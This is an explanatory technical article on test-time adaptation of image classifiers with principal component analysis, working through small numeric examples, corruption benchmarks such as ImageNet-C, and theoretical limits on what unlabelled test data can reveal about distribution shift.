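# Test-time adaptation with principal component analysis, and what it assumes about the distribution shift

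## What test-time adaptation and principal component analysis do

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical technique that finds the directions along which data varies most. Some test-time adaptation methods use principal components to correct what a model computes when the distribution of its inputs has shifted from that of its training data.

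A traffic camera might use a neural network, trained on clear daytime pictures, to sort passing vehicles into cars, vans and lorries. The network turns each picture into a feature, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its last layer, the head, turns that feature into a score for each class. If the sensor ages, or the road authority moves the camera to a darker junction, the pictures become grainy. A person can still recognise the lorries, but the network makes more mistakes because the grain alters the features and the head fits only features from clear pictures.

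Ordinary retraining would need labelled grainy pictures, and there are none. The original training pictures may also be unavailable. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, point out that a supplier may ship a model without its data because of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and that reprocessing the data during use may take too much computation. They call the setting where only the model and the stream of grainy pictures are available fully test-time adaptation. Some PCA methods relax this setting a little by computing a small summary of the training features before deployment and storing it with the model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search*, store a summary of about 0.05 MB with a 330 MB model, then discard the training data.

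The training distribution is called the source, and the shifted distribution the model encounters in use is called the target. Older fields also address the difference between the two. Domain adaptation trains on source and target data together. Source-free adaptation doesn't use the source data, but it processes the whole target set before making any predictions. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) use "test-time" only for methods that adapt during inference.

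### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) of an input x and its label y can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. The grainy camera is a case of this: the pictures look different, but a picture of a lorry is still a picture of a lorry. Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose a motorway closes and freight traffic takes the road past the camera, so that lorries rise from 5% of vehicles to 40%, each looking just as lorries looked before. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. If the authority decides that large vans now count as lorries, the same picture has a new right answer. (Xiao and Snoek use the last term more strictly, for cases where p(x) stays fixed, and give a change of annotation method as an example.)

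Xiao and Snoek find that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift. In practice, different kinds of shift can occur together. For example, nightfall can make images grainier and also increase the share of lorries in them.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

PCA starts from a table with one row per example and one column per measurement. For the camera, each row is a picture and each column is one entry of its feature. In a small example, the network's features have only two entries, and the four training pictures have the features (7, 6), (5, 8), (1, 4) and (3, 2).

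1. Centre the data. The mean is (4, 5), and subtracting it leaves (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Stack these as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n, where n is the number of examples. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other positions hold the covariances between entries. Here C has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, which rescales the variances and leaves the directions alone.
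3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along v. In the example v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 8 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 2, so the first direction carries 80% of the total variance.
4. Project. The score of an example along a direction is the dot product of the two. The first picture, centred at (3, 1), scores 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 along v₁ and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 along v₂.
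5. Reconstruct from the directions worth keeping. With v₁ alone, the first picture becomes 2.83 × v₁ = (2, 2), and adding back the mean gives (6, 7) in place of (7, 6).

The reconstruction has lost (1, −1), a vector of squared length 2. Each of the other three pictures also loses a squared length of 2, so the average squared loss is 2. This average always equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and no other choice of equally many directions makes it smaller. The directions that a method keeps span its principal subspace, and everything at right angles to them is the residual subspace. This example keeps one direction out of two, but at realistic size the share kept is much smaller. Luo and colleagues keep 16 directions out of 768.

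Software often computes the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the centred data, X = UΣVᵀ, instead of forming the covariance matrix C. *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) explains that a matrix sends the unit circle to an ellipse. The singular values, on the diagonal of Σ, are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, and the columns of V are the input directions that land on those axes. Since XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ, the columns of V are also the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue is σ²/n, where σ is the corresponding singular value. For the four pictures, the singular values are about 5.66 and 2.83, and 5.66²/4 is about 8, which matches the eigenvalue found from C. A truncated SVD computes only the first few directions.

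None of these steps used labels. PCA ranks directions by variance, and treating that ranking as a ranking of importance is a further assumption, which Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, calls "strong, and sometimes, incorrect". The leading direction in the camera's features might separate lorries from cars, but it might equally separate noon from dusk.

### The corruption benchmarks

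Most measurements in this field use artificially corrupted photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set. CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The first corruption, Gaussian noise, appears in low light and corresponds to the traffic camera example. The corruptions don't change the labels or their proportions, so each copy is close to a pure case of covariate shift. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the corruptions.

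Two scores on the same benchmark, such as ImageNet-C, may not be comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the mean corruption error (mCE). For each of the 15 corruptions, they add up a model's error over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network, then average the results. On this scale AlexNet scores 100, and ResNet-50, a widely used network with 23.9% error on clean images, scores 76.7. Other papers report plain error or accuracy, sometimes averaged over all severities and sometimes at severity 5 only.

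### Batch-statistics adaptation

PCA methods need to outperform two simpler methods that work on the network's normalization layers. For each channel of its input, a batch-normalization layer standardizes the value x to (x − μ)/σ, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, and the layer keeps running averages of them for use at test time. On grainy pictures these stored averages are wrong, so every later layer receives values outside the range it was trained on.

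Batch-statistics adaptation replaces the stored μ and σ with those of the test batch. It computes no gradient and changes no learned weight. Two groups tested it on the corruption benchmarks at about the same time: Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, and Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider and colleagues also blend the two sources of information:

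μ = (N·μₛ + n·μₜ)/(N + n)

Here μₛ is the stored mean, μₜ is the mean of the n test images, and N is the weight given to the stored mean, measured in images. The variance is combined the same way.

The gain is large for such a small change. Averaged over all severities of ImageNet-C, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when Schneider and colleagues computed the statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption, and to 48.6% with batches of eight. The method is exact if the shift changes only the mean and variance of each channel, and it needs the whole batch to share that change. When Schneider and colleagues tested the second condition by shuffling corruptions and severities together, adaptation barely changed the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. The method also did not help a very large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion images, whose mCE worsened slightly from 45.7 to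 47.3. Nado and colleagues found weaker performance under more natural kinds of shift.

### Entropy minimization

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, goes one step further and learns from the model's own predictions. The quantity it reduces is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. Entropy is low when the prediction is confident. If the camera's network gives car, van and lorry the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 (with natural logarithms); at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is 0.39. Wang and colleagues chose this objective because, on corrupted images, confident predictions were more often right and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. These are correlations over many images, and lowering the entropy of a confident mistake only entrenches it.

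Tent discards the stored normalization statistics. For each batch, it runs a forward pass in which every normalization layer computes μ and σ from that batch, and the network outputs its predictions. A backward pass then computes the gradient of the predictions' entropy with respect to the scales γ and shifts β, and a gradient step updates them. By default, the update comes after the prediction, so it benefits the next batch rather than the current one. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the result never improved on the unadapted model.

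In the Tent experiments, the unadapted network had an error of 40.8% on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Batch statistics alone reduced the error to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, averaged over severities, the error was 49.9% with batch statistics and 44.0% with Tent. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C comes from batch statistics, which involve no learning, so a PCA method that reports its gain only over the unadapted network has not yet shown very much.

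### Episodic and online evaluation

Test-time adaptation can be episodic or online. In episodic adaptation, the model returns to its original state after every batch or every single input, so no prediction depends on earlier ones. In online adaptation, the model keeps its adjustments as it processes later inputs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) calls these test-time batch adaptation and online test-time adaptation.

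Tent is designed to run online, on batches of images. The entropy of a single image's prediction can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the class that is already most likely. A batch prevents this because its images must share one set of scales and shifts. The problem also doesn't arise when a single image yields many predictions. Wang and colleagues used a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, adapted it to one image at a time, resetting it after each, and raised the overlap with the correct labelling from 28.8% to 36.4%.

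Luo and colleagues showed how much the choice matters by running the same methods under different rules on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The unadapted vision transformer had an accuracy of 55.03%. CAZO, a method that tunes small added layers without backpropagation, reached 55.40% when it reset after every image, 58.14% when it carried its state from image to image, and 63.21% when it carried its state across batches of 64. Luo and colleagues' own PCA method was more accurate than CAZO under the first two rules and less accurate under the third. However, three other methods fell to near-chance accuracy when they carried their state from image to image.

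Papers use these terms differently. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) calls a model "episodic" if it resets only when a new corruption begins, which by the definition above is online adaptation with occasional resets. In the "continual" protocol, the corruptions follow one another without a reset, usually at severity 5. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) warns against treating scores from that protocol as a proxy for performance in real deployment.

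### Five operations on principal components

Methods that use principal components differ in what they do with them, and the four training pictures are enough to show how.

The simplest operation is filtering, which projects a feature onto the principal subspace and reconstructs it. Suppose grain moves the first picture's feature from (7, 6) to (8, 5). Keeping only v₁ reconstructs both the clean and the grainy feature as (6, 7), so the grain no longer makes a difference. If the grain had moved the feature along v₁ instead, to (8, 7), filtering would have removed none of the error.

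A second operation matches the mean and variance of the test scores to those of the training scores. If the scores of a test batch along v₁ have mean 3 and variance 2, and the training scores had mean 0 and variance 8, the operation subtracts 3 from each test score and doubles the result.

One can also move a feature z along a principal direction v₁ by replacing z with z + p·v₁ and choosing p using a criterion that needs no labels, such as low entropy.

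Removing a direction means subtracting a feature's component along it. This makes sense when the direction carries variation irrelevant to the label, such as when v₁ separates noon from dusk. Removing v₁ turns (7, 6) into (5, 4), discarding the part that filtering would have kept.

The last operation aligns whole subspaces or covariances. To align subspaces, it computes a second set of principal directions from the test features and maps them onto the training set's directions. To align covariances, it transforms the test features so that their full covariance matrix again has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5).

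## Deciding whether the shift is one that PCA can correct

Each operation on principal components undoes only one kind of change in the features. Choosing an operation therefore requires some idea of which direction the shift moves the features in and whether that direction matters for predicting the label. Unlabelled test data can help identify the direction, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the direction matters for the label.

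### Splitting the displacement

Let z be the feature that the network computes from a test picture, and let z₀ be the feature it would have computed from a clean version of the same picture. The difference d = z − z₀ is the displacement. If the columns of a matrix V are the principal directions that a method keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, then P = VVᵀ projects any vector onto the principal subspace. The displacement splits into two parts:

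d = a + b, where a = Pd and b = d − Pd.

Part a lies inside the principal subspace and part b lies in the residual subspace. Now suppose a method adds a correction Vp, a combination of the kept directions with coefficients p. The error that remains is

z + Vp − z₀ = (a + Vp) + b.

The bracket lies in the principal subspace and b is at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras

‖z + Vp − z₀‖² = ‖a + Vp‖² + ‖b‖².

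The coefficients appear only in the first term, so the best choice of them cancels a completely and leaves ‖b‖² unchanged. Luo and colleagues prove this for their own method, which searches for the p that makes the prediction most confident, but it holds for any method that only adds a combination of the kept directions to the feature.

Suppose a clean feature is (3, 1, 0), the shift displaces it by (1, −0.5, 2), and PCA keeps the first two axes. The network then computes (4, 0.5, 2), with a squared error of 1 + 0.25 + 4 = 5.25. The best correction restores the first two coordinates, giving (3, 1, 2), but the squared error is still 4, or about 76% of the original.

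The head determines whether that remainder does any harm. Suppose the head reports a lorry when −z₁ + 4z₂ is positive. The clean feature scores 1, the displaced feature scores −2, and the corrected feature scores 1 again. The head gives the third axis no weight, so its prediction is the same as on the clean feature even though most of the squared error remains. If the score were −z₁ + 4z₂ − z₃ instead, the corrected feature would score −1 and the network would still miss the lorry. Raising the second entry by another 0.5 would bring this score back to 1, but only by adding one error to offset another. Without the label, there is no way to know which direction to move the feature or how far.

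Filtering instead removes b and leaves a in place. In the example, it returns (4, 0.5, 0) and removes 76% of the squared error, but the first head still gives this feature a score of −2 and misses the lorry. Filtering also discards any part of the clean feature that lies in the residual subspace, which adds to the error. The clean feature in this example has no such part.

The clean feature isn't available in deployment, but a developer who can imitate the corruption can still estimate the displacement without labels, by adding artificial grain to stored clean pictures, running both versions through the network and taking the difference between their features. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the artificial grain matches the real corruption. The displacement also varies from picture to picture, so a correction shared by a whole batch can at best cancel the average of a.

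### What each operation assumes

Filtering assumes that the noise is in the weak components. Suppose grain adds the same variance s² in every direction, independently of the clean feature. Keeping a direction whose clean variance is λ adds s² to the average squared error, and dropping it adds λ, so dropping it reduces the error only if λ is smaller than s². The four training pictures had variances of 8 along v₁ and 2 along v₂, so dropping v₂ reduces the error when s² = 3 but increases it when s² = 1.

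A filter that can only shrink components assumes that the shift adds noise. This fits sensor grain fairly well, but blur removes detail, which the filter cannot restore. *Test-Time Adaptation with Principal Component Analysis* (Cordier, Bouvier and colleagues, 2022) placed such a filter after the first layer of a network and tested it on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Under Gaussian noise, the filter's error was 25.5%, against 28.1% for batch-statistics adaptation. The filter did worse than batch-statistics adaptation under defocus blur (14.8% against 12.8%) and reduced contrast (14.6% against 12.6%). Cordier and colleagues observed that some corruptions lower the singular values, and they offer this as an explanation for the worse results.

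Matching means and variances assumes that, without the shift, the target features would have the same mean and variance as the source features along each principal direction. *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea for networks that output a number, such as a person's age estimated from a photograph. If the photographs become grainy but show the same sort of people, any change in the mean comes from the grain and is worth removing. If the camera moves to a school, the people are younger, so the mean of the features should change, and matching it to the source pulls the estimates back towards adult ages. The corrected features match the source as well under this label shift as they do in the grainy case.

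Correcting a feature by moving it along source components assumes that the distribution shift moved it along directions in which the training data already varied. A darker picture of a junction fits this assumption if the training pictures ranged from noon to dusk, but a corruption unlike anything in the training set may not. On ImageNet-C pictures with reduced contrast, the vision transformer used by Luo and colleagues had an accuracy of 32.0% without adaptation and 30.8% with their method when it shared one correction across each batch of 64. FOA, which tunes extra inputs to the transformer and can therefore change the features as the network computes them, reached 62.8%. These results are consistent with low contrast moving features in directions outside the 16 that Luo and colleagues' method keeps, but the two methods also have different objectives, so the comparison doesn't establish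 the cause.

PCA may be unable to correct some shifts. A ResNet-50 classified only 0.72% of the low-contrast pictures correctly before adaptation and 0.25% after it. Luo and colleagues suggest that in such cases the features no longer carry the information that the head needs.

Removing a direction assumes that nuisance directions are at right angles to the directions that carry the label. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) make altered copies of each test image, find the directions along which the copies' features vary most, and subtract them. In their model, causal factors determine the label, non-causal factors affect only the image, and the shift changes only the distribution of the non-causal factors. Their method also needs the alterations to leave the causal part of the feature unchanged. Tissue slides with a different stain fit this model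 if the diagnosis depends on cell shape and the alterations change only the colour. The traffic camera does not meet the requirement on alterations if the altered copies include zoomed pictures, because apparent size helps to tell lorries from vans and the method would remove it.

If the label direction only partly overlaps with the removed direction, some of the distance between classes remains. For two classes separated along the label direction, the distance is multiplied by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. About 87% of the distance remains at 60°, but only half at 30°.

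Liu and colleagues also work out when removing directions changes a prediction. With two classes, the score is the sum of the contributions from the removed and kept directions. Suppose a positive score means "lorry" and the vehicle is a lorry. If the removed directions contribute −3 and the kept ones +1, the total is −2, and removal corrects the mistake. If the contributions are +3 and −1, the prediction was right and removal makes it wrong. A correct prediction stays correct if the kept directions alone favour the true class. These conditions depend on the true label, so a deployed system can't check them.

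Aligning covariances assumes that the source and target features differ by a simple linear map. Let Cₛ and Cₜ be the source and target covariance matrices, and write C^(1/2) for the symmetric matrix whose square is C. Alignment looks for a matrix M such that MCₜMᵀ = Cₛ. One solution is

M = Cₛ^(1/2) Cₜ^(−1/2),

but Cₛ^(1/2) R Cₜ^(−1/2) is also a solution for every rotation or reflection R, because RRᵀ is the identity and drops out. The covariances therefore determine the map only up to R. Leaving R out is correct if the shift merely stretched or shrank the features along the source's own principal directions, as a change in the sensor's gain might. It is wrong if the shift also turned them. A new viewing angle that affects tall and low vehicles differently may not correspond to any linear map at all.

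### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

The missing R can determine every prediction. After centring, the four training pictures had the features (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Suppose the first two are lorries and the last two are cars, and the head predicts a lorry when the two entries sum to more than zero. Suppose also that a test batch has exactly these four features.

In one world nothing has changed, and all four predictions are right. In the other, the shift has turned every feature by 180° about the mean, so that (3, 1) now comes from a car whose clean feature was (−3, −1), and all four predictions are wrong. The unlabelled features are the same in both worlds, so anything computed from them is also the same, including the mean, the covariance, the principal directions and the entropy of the predictions. Turning the features back by 180° would correct all four predictions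 in the second world but make all four wrong in the first.

*Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (Danda, Challa and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of example with two interlocking crescents, one for each class. It also proves that, under some regularity conditions, matching the distributions perfectly also matches every corrected example to its clean counterpart if two further conditions hold. The family of corrections must contain one that restores the clean data, and no two different corrections in the family may produce the same distribution. Rotations break the second condition.

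Danda and colleagues therefore also prove a local version, which requires only that no rival solution lies close to the starting point. Their method starts from a correction that does nothing, and they argue that the condition holds there because the classifier still does better than chance on corrupted images. This argument is reasonable for mild corruption, but it doesn't prove that any particular shift meets the condition.

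Matching can also fail when the shift isn't a rotation. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example on a line. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. The same rule, "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2", is correct for all source and target inputs, so the example is consistent with covariate shift.

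A classifier that has learned only the source threshold labels every target input 1 and is right half the time. Matching the means subtracts 2 from each target input, which makes the two distributions identical but makes the classifier wrong on every target input. Zhao and colleagues show that after such an alignment the source error and the target error of any classifier add up to 1, so lowering the source error raises the target error. When the class proportions differ, they also prove a lower bound on the combined error of methods that give source and target features the same distribution.

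### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned the argument from two worlds into theorems. Their learner receives a labelled sample from the source and an unlabelled sample from the target, and it must output a classifier for the target. They compare the result with a fixed set H of candidate classifiers and examine three assumptions:

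- The input distributions are close. The distance between them is twice the largest difference in probability that source and target assign to any region where two candidates disagree.
- One candidate does well on both. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single candidate achieves.
- Covariate shift holds.

Covariate shift combined with only a small λ or only a small distance does not guarantee success. The two theorems have the same form. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and an unlabelled target distribution with the following property. For any learner and any sample sizes, the target can be labelled so that covariate shift holds, the assumed quantity (λ or the distance) is at most ε, and the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The theorem about λ requires a set of inputs on which the regions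 where the candidates predict 1 are nested and number more than two, as with thresholds on a line. The theorem about distance requires the VC dimension of H, a measure of its capacity, to be much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

The proof of the second theorem places source inputs at the odd multiples of a tiny number, all with label 0, and target inputs at the even multiples. A simple classifier can barely tell the two distributions apart. The proof then considers two cases, one where every target label is 1 and one where every target label is 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases because source and target share no points. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, its errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one of them it fails with probability at least 1/2. Covariate shift is a weak assumption for the same reason. It constrains the labels only on inputs that source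 and target share, and two photos are almost never exactly the same.

Ben-David and colleagues also show how adaptation can increase error. In their example, the source covers the line from 0 to 1, and every input has label 1 except in a short stretch near the right end, where the label is 0. The target covers only the part beyond that stretch. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the source gives the target inputs label 0, while reweighting the source sample to resemble the target gives them label 1. The unlabelled target data is the same whether the true target labels are 1 or 0, but reweighting takes the error from 100% to almost nothing if they are 1, and from almost nothing to 100% if they are 0.

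These results also cover test-time adaptation, since a trained model contains no more information about the target's labels than the labelled sample it came from. However, they are worst-case results and don't show how often real shifts behave this badly. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a positive result from earlier work, that for every candidate, the source and target errors differ by at most λ plus the distance. If both quantities are small, a model trained only on the source already does well, and adaptation is unnecessary. If the distance is large, adaptation can help more but needs a further assumption, usually based on knowledge of what caused the shift. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that well-chosen assumptions can still make meaningful guarantees possible.

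### A guarantee for test data inside the training subspace

Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020) prove one such guarantee in *On Model Identification and Out-of-Sample Prediction of Principal Component Regression*. Principal component regression replaces a table of noisy measurements with its leading principal components and then fits a linear model to them. They assume that each response is y = ⟨x, β*⟩ + noise, where β* is a fixed vector of weights, and that the analyst observes x only with noise added. Let X and X′ be the noise-free training and test tables, with sizes n × p and m × p and ranks r and r′.

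The central condition is subspace inclusion:

rowspan(X′) ⊆ rowspan(X).

Every noise-free test row must be a linear combination of noise-free training rows. The two sets of rows may otherwise follow completely different distributions.

The remaining conditions concern noise and scale. The entries of X and X′ are at most 1 in size, and the noise is independent with mean zero and light tails. The method must keep exactly r components of the training table and r′ of the test table. Within each table, the non-zero singular values must be of comparable size, which keeps the signal well above the noise. The weights β* lie in the row space of X, with a length that doesn't shrink towards zero and absolute values that sum to at most the order of √p. With bounded responses, predictions clipped to the same bounds and no missing entries, the expected squared error on the test rows is then, apart from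 a negligible term, at most

C · r³ · log(max(n, m)·p) · [ max(1, p/m)/min(n, p) + max(n, p)/min(n, p)² + 1/m ] · ‖β*‖₁²

where C depends only on the noise and ‖β*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The error here is the gap between the prediction and the noise-free response. If n, m and p grow in proportion while the other quantities stay fixed, the bound falls like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate was 1/√n.

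The three-entry example shows why inclusion matters. If the training rows vary only along the first two axes, they contain no information about the weight of the third, and the regression sets it to zero. The prediction for a test row of (4, 0.5, 2) is then correct only if the true third weight is zero.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the inclusion condition in simulations. The error was about the same across four different test distributions that all satisfied inclusion. It was almost a thousand times larger for test rows that had the training distribution but violated inclusion than for rows that had a different distribution but satisfied it.

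The theorem supports the idea behind the PCA methods more than it supports any particular method. It assumes linear regression with the same β* before and after the shift, which excludes concept shift. It also assumes that the noise has mean zero, so a corruption that moves all features by a constant amount counts as part of X′ and must lie in the training subspace. Finally, it requires the right number of components, and Agarwal and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong number to future work.

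Some networks do produce low-rank features. Adachi and colleagues found that the 2,048-entry features of a network trained to read house numbers as numerical values occupied only 14 dimensions, and those of a network trained to estimate age occupied 76. With so many dimensions unused, a new corruption can push features out of the training subspace in many directions.

One can check for this without labels. Adachi and colleagues reconstruct each test feature from the source mean and the source directions, then measure how far the feature is from its reconstruction. Comparing this distance with the distance for clean held-out pictures gives a rough idea of the size of b. They used this distance to see how adaptation changed the features. Their own method updates the network's normalization layers, so it can also reduce b, which a correction added to the finished feature cannot do. It reduced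 the distance with fewer source directions than the alternatives needed. On a head-pose dataset, the competing methods left features further from the source subspace than no adaptation did. A small distance does not prove that the predictions are sound, because the 180° turn that mislabelled all four pictures would not change it.

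## Choosing the data, the layer and the number of components

Every operation on principal components needs a basis, which is the set of directions the operation keeps, corrects or removes. PCA can produce very different bases from the same network, depending on its input.

### What to compute the directions from

| Computed from | Stored with the model | Source data | What the leading directions are |
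|---|---|---|---|
| Source features | The directions, often with the mean and variances | Needed once, before deployment | The largest variations in the training data |
| The current test batch | Nothing | Not needed | The largest variations in that batch, including noise |
| Altered copies of one input | Nothing except the list of alterations | Not needed | The strongest responses to those alterations |
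| Text embeddings of class names | The embeddings | Not needed | The largest differences between the names |
| The head's weights | Nothing new | Not needed | The directions that change the class scores most |

The variance of source features depends partly on how common each class was in training. Suppose the features of lorries differ from those of other vehicles by δ on average along some direction, and lorries make up a share π of the pictures. This difference adds π(1 − π)δ² to the variance along that direction. When lorries are 5% of traffic, it adds about 0.05δ². If the motorway closes and their share rises to 40%, it adds 0.24δ², about five times as much. A direction that is essential for recognising a rare class can therefore rank low in a source basis, but higher in a basis computed from a test batch where the class is more common, even if the class looks the same in both.

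A test batch can reveal variation absent from the training data. However, if the shift moves every feature by the same amount, centring the batch removes that shift before PCA begins, and only comparing the batch mean with the stored source mean will reveal it. A batch of n images also yields at most n − 1 principal components. *Domain Alignment Meets Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) describes a method that stores a source basis and computes a second from the target features.

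With altered copies, the meaning of the directions depends on who chose the alterations. Liu and colleagues, for instance, treat the directions as a nuisance and remove them.

Text embeddings are available in models such as CLIP, which map pictures and phrases into one feature space and choose the class whose name lies closest to the picture. Some methods take their directions from these embeddings. Others, such as the one in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), use them to initialise class means. The class-name embeddings also act as the model's head, because each class's score is the dot product of its embedding with the picture's feature. Three class names give at most two directions after centring, and the pictures may vary mostly along others.

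Let W be the weight matrix of an ordinary linear head, with one row per class, and let W = UΣVᵀ be its SVD. Moving a feature by one unit along the j-th column of V changes the class scores by a vector of length σⱼ, the j-th singular value. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses the columns of V with large singular values as its principal directions. However, a direction can have a large singular value because it raises every class score equally, which doesn't change the predicted class.

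### High variance and high effect on the output

A source basis ranks directions by how much the features vary, while a head basis ranks them by how strongly they affect the output. The two rankings can be opposite. Take the variances from the four training pictures, 8 along v₁ and 2 along v₂, and suppose that a head computes the output

0.1s₁ + 2s₂

from the scores s₁ and s₂ along the two directions. A move of one standard deviation along v₁ changes the output by 0.1 × 2.83 ≈ 0.28. The same move along v₂ changes it by 2 × 1.41 ≈ 2.83. In general, a direction v with variance λ contributes λ(w·v)² to the variance of the output, where w is the head's weight vector. Here the contributions are 0.08 and 8. Keeping only v₁ preserves 80% of the variance of the features but 1% of the variance of the output.

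The head's ranking is also incomplete, because the weights contain no information about how far a shift moves the features. For example, an error of 30 along v₁ changes this output by 3, more than an error of 1 along v₂ does.

In trained regression networks, directions with more variance also tend to have more effect on the output. Adachi and colleagues weight each source direction by 1 + |w·v|, so that directions with more effect on the output count for more. Across the top 100 directions, the correlation between this weight and the variance was between 0.78 and 0.92 on three datasets. Part of this correlation may come from unused directions, since only 14 of the 100 directions have any variance in the network that reads house numbers.

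Yang and colleagues used pairs of clean and corrupted ImageNet pictures to test how much the head's different directions matter for classification. In the corrupted picture's feature, they replaced the coordinates along the high-gain directions (those with large singular values) with the clean picture's coordinates. This recovered 97% of the accuracy that a vision transformer had lost to corruption, while replacing only the other coordinates recovered 39%. The high-gain directions made up nearly half of the feature space, so the experiment doesn't show that correcting a handful of directions would be enough.

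### Early and late layers

Correcting the last feature takes little compute. Luo and colleagues run the network once per picture and then try 96 corrections, each of which needs only a pass through the head. Their method takes about 17 billion arithmetic operations per picture, compared with 691 billion for CAZO, which must rerun every layer after the ones it tunes. The last feature is also the only place where the head's weights directly show how moving the feature along a direction changes the output. The effect of moving an earlier feature also depends on the nonlinear layers between it and the head, so it changes from picture to picture.

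Early layers suit filtering better, and Cordier and colleagues place their filter after the first. Sensor grain is roughly independent from pixel to pixel, so near the input it is closer to what a filter assumes, which is equal noise in every direction. Deeper in the network, the same grain can shift the features consistently in one direction, for example towards those of rough surfaces, and dropping weak components will not remove that shift. An early correction also acts before later layers have discarded information. However, the leading directions of an early layer mostly describe properties like brightness and edges, which have little to do with the classes.

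Early layers can also provide more data for the PCA. A convolutional layer computes a vector of channel values at each position in the picture. If every position counts as one example, a map of 32 by 32 positions gives 1,024 vectors of perhaps 64 entries each, whereas a last layer gives one vector per picture, often with 768 or 2,048 entries. The 1,024 vectors are equivalent to fewer independent examples, because neighbouring positions resemble each other.

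These arguments follow from how the layers work. They are not a measured comparison of the same method at different depths.

### How many components to keep

The rank of the covariance matrix is the number of independent directions with non-zero variance, which a developer can count on source data before deployment. In Adachi and colleagues' house-number network, the rank is 14 although 353 feature entries vary, so counting the varying entries would give far too many directions. In a small network that predicts Californian house prices, the rank was 40 out of 100. Their method did well when the number of components was near the rank, but became unstable far above it on two of three image datasets. If every direction has some noise, however, the rank equals the full dimension (or one less than the number of samples, if that is smaller), and the developer has to decide how small a variance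 counts as zero.

A more common rule keeps the smallest number k of components whose variances reach a chosen share of the total:

(λ₁ + … + λₖ)/(λ₁ + … + λₚ) ≥ τ,

where p is the number of dimensions and τ might be 0.8. Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, illustrates the idea with the frequencies of 38 genes at 400 places in Europe, where the first three components explain 27%, 18% and 11% of the variance. Johnstone also gives an example that shows how the rule can mislead. Ten observations of ten unrelated variables, each with a true variance of 1, produced sample variances along the principal directions ranging from 0.003 to 3.07. The top four made up 85% of the total, so an 80% rule would keep four directions and drop six, although the true variance is the same in all ten.

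Yang and colleagues apply the same formula to the head, with the squared singular values σⱼ² in place of the variances. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 353 of their transformer's 768 directions, and their results changed little over a wide range of thresholds. This rule has no sampling error because the weights are known exactly, but it doesn't account for how the features vary.

Luo and colleagues compared 8, 16 and 32 components and chose 16, which gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C. That comparison needed labelled corrupted images, and the best number may differ for another network or distribution shift.

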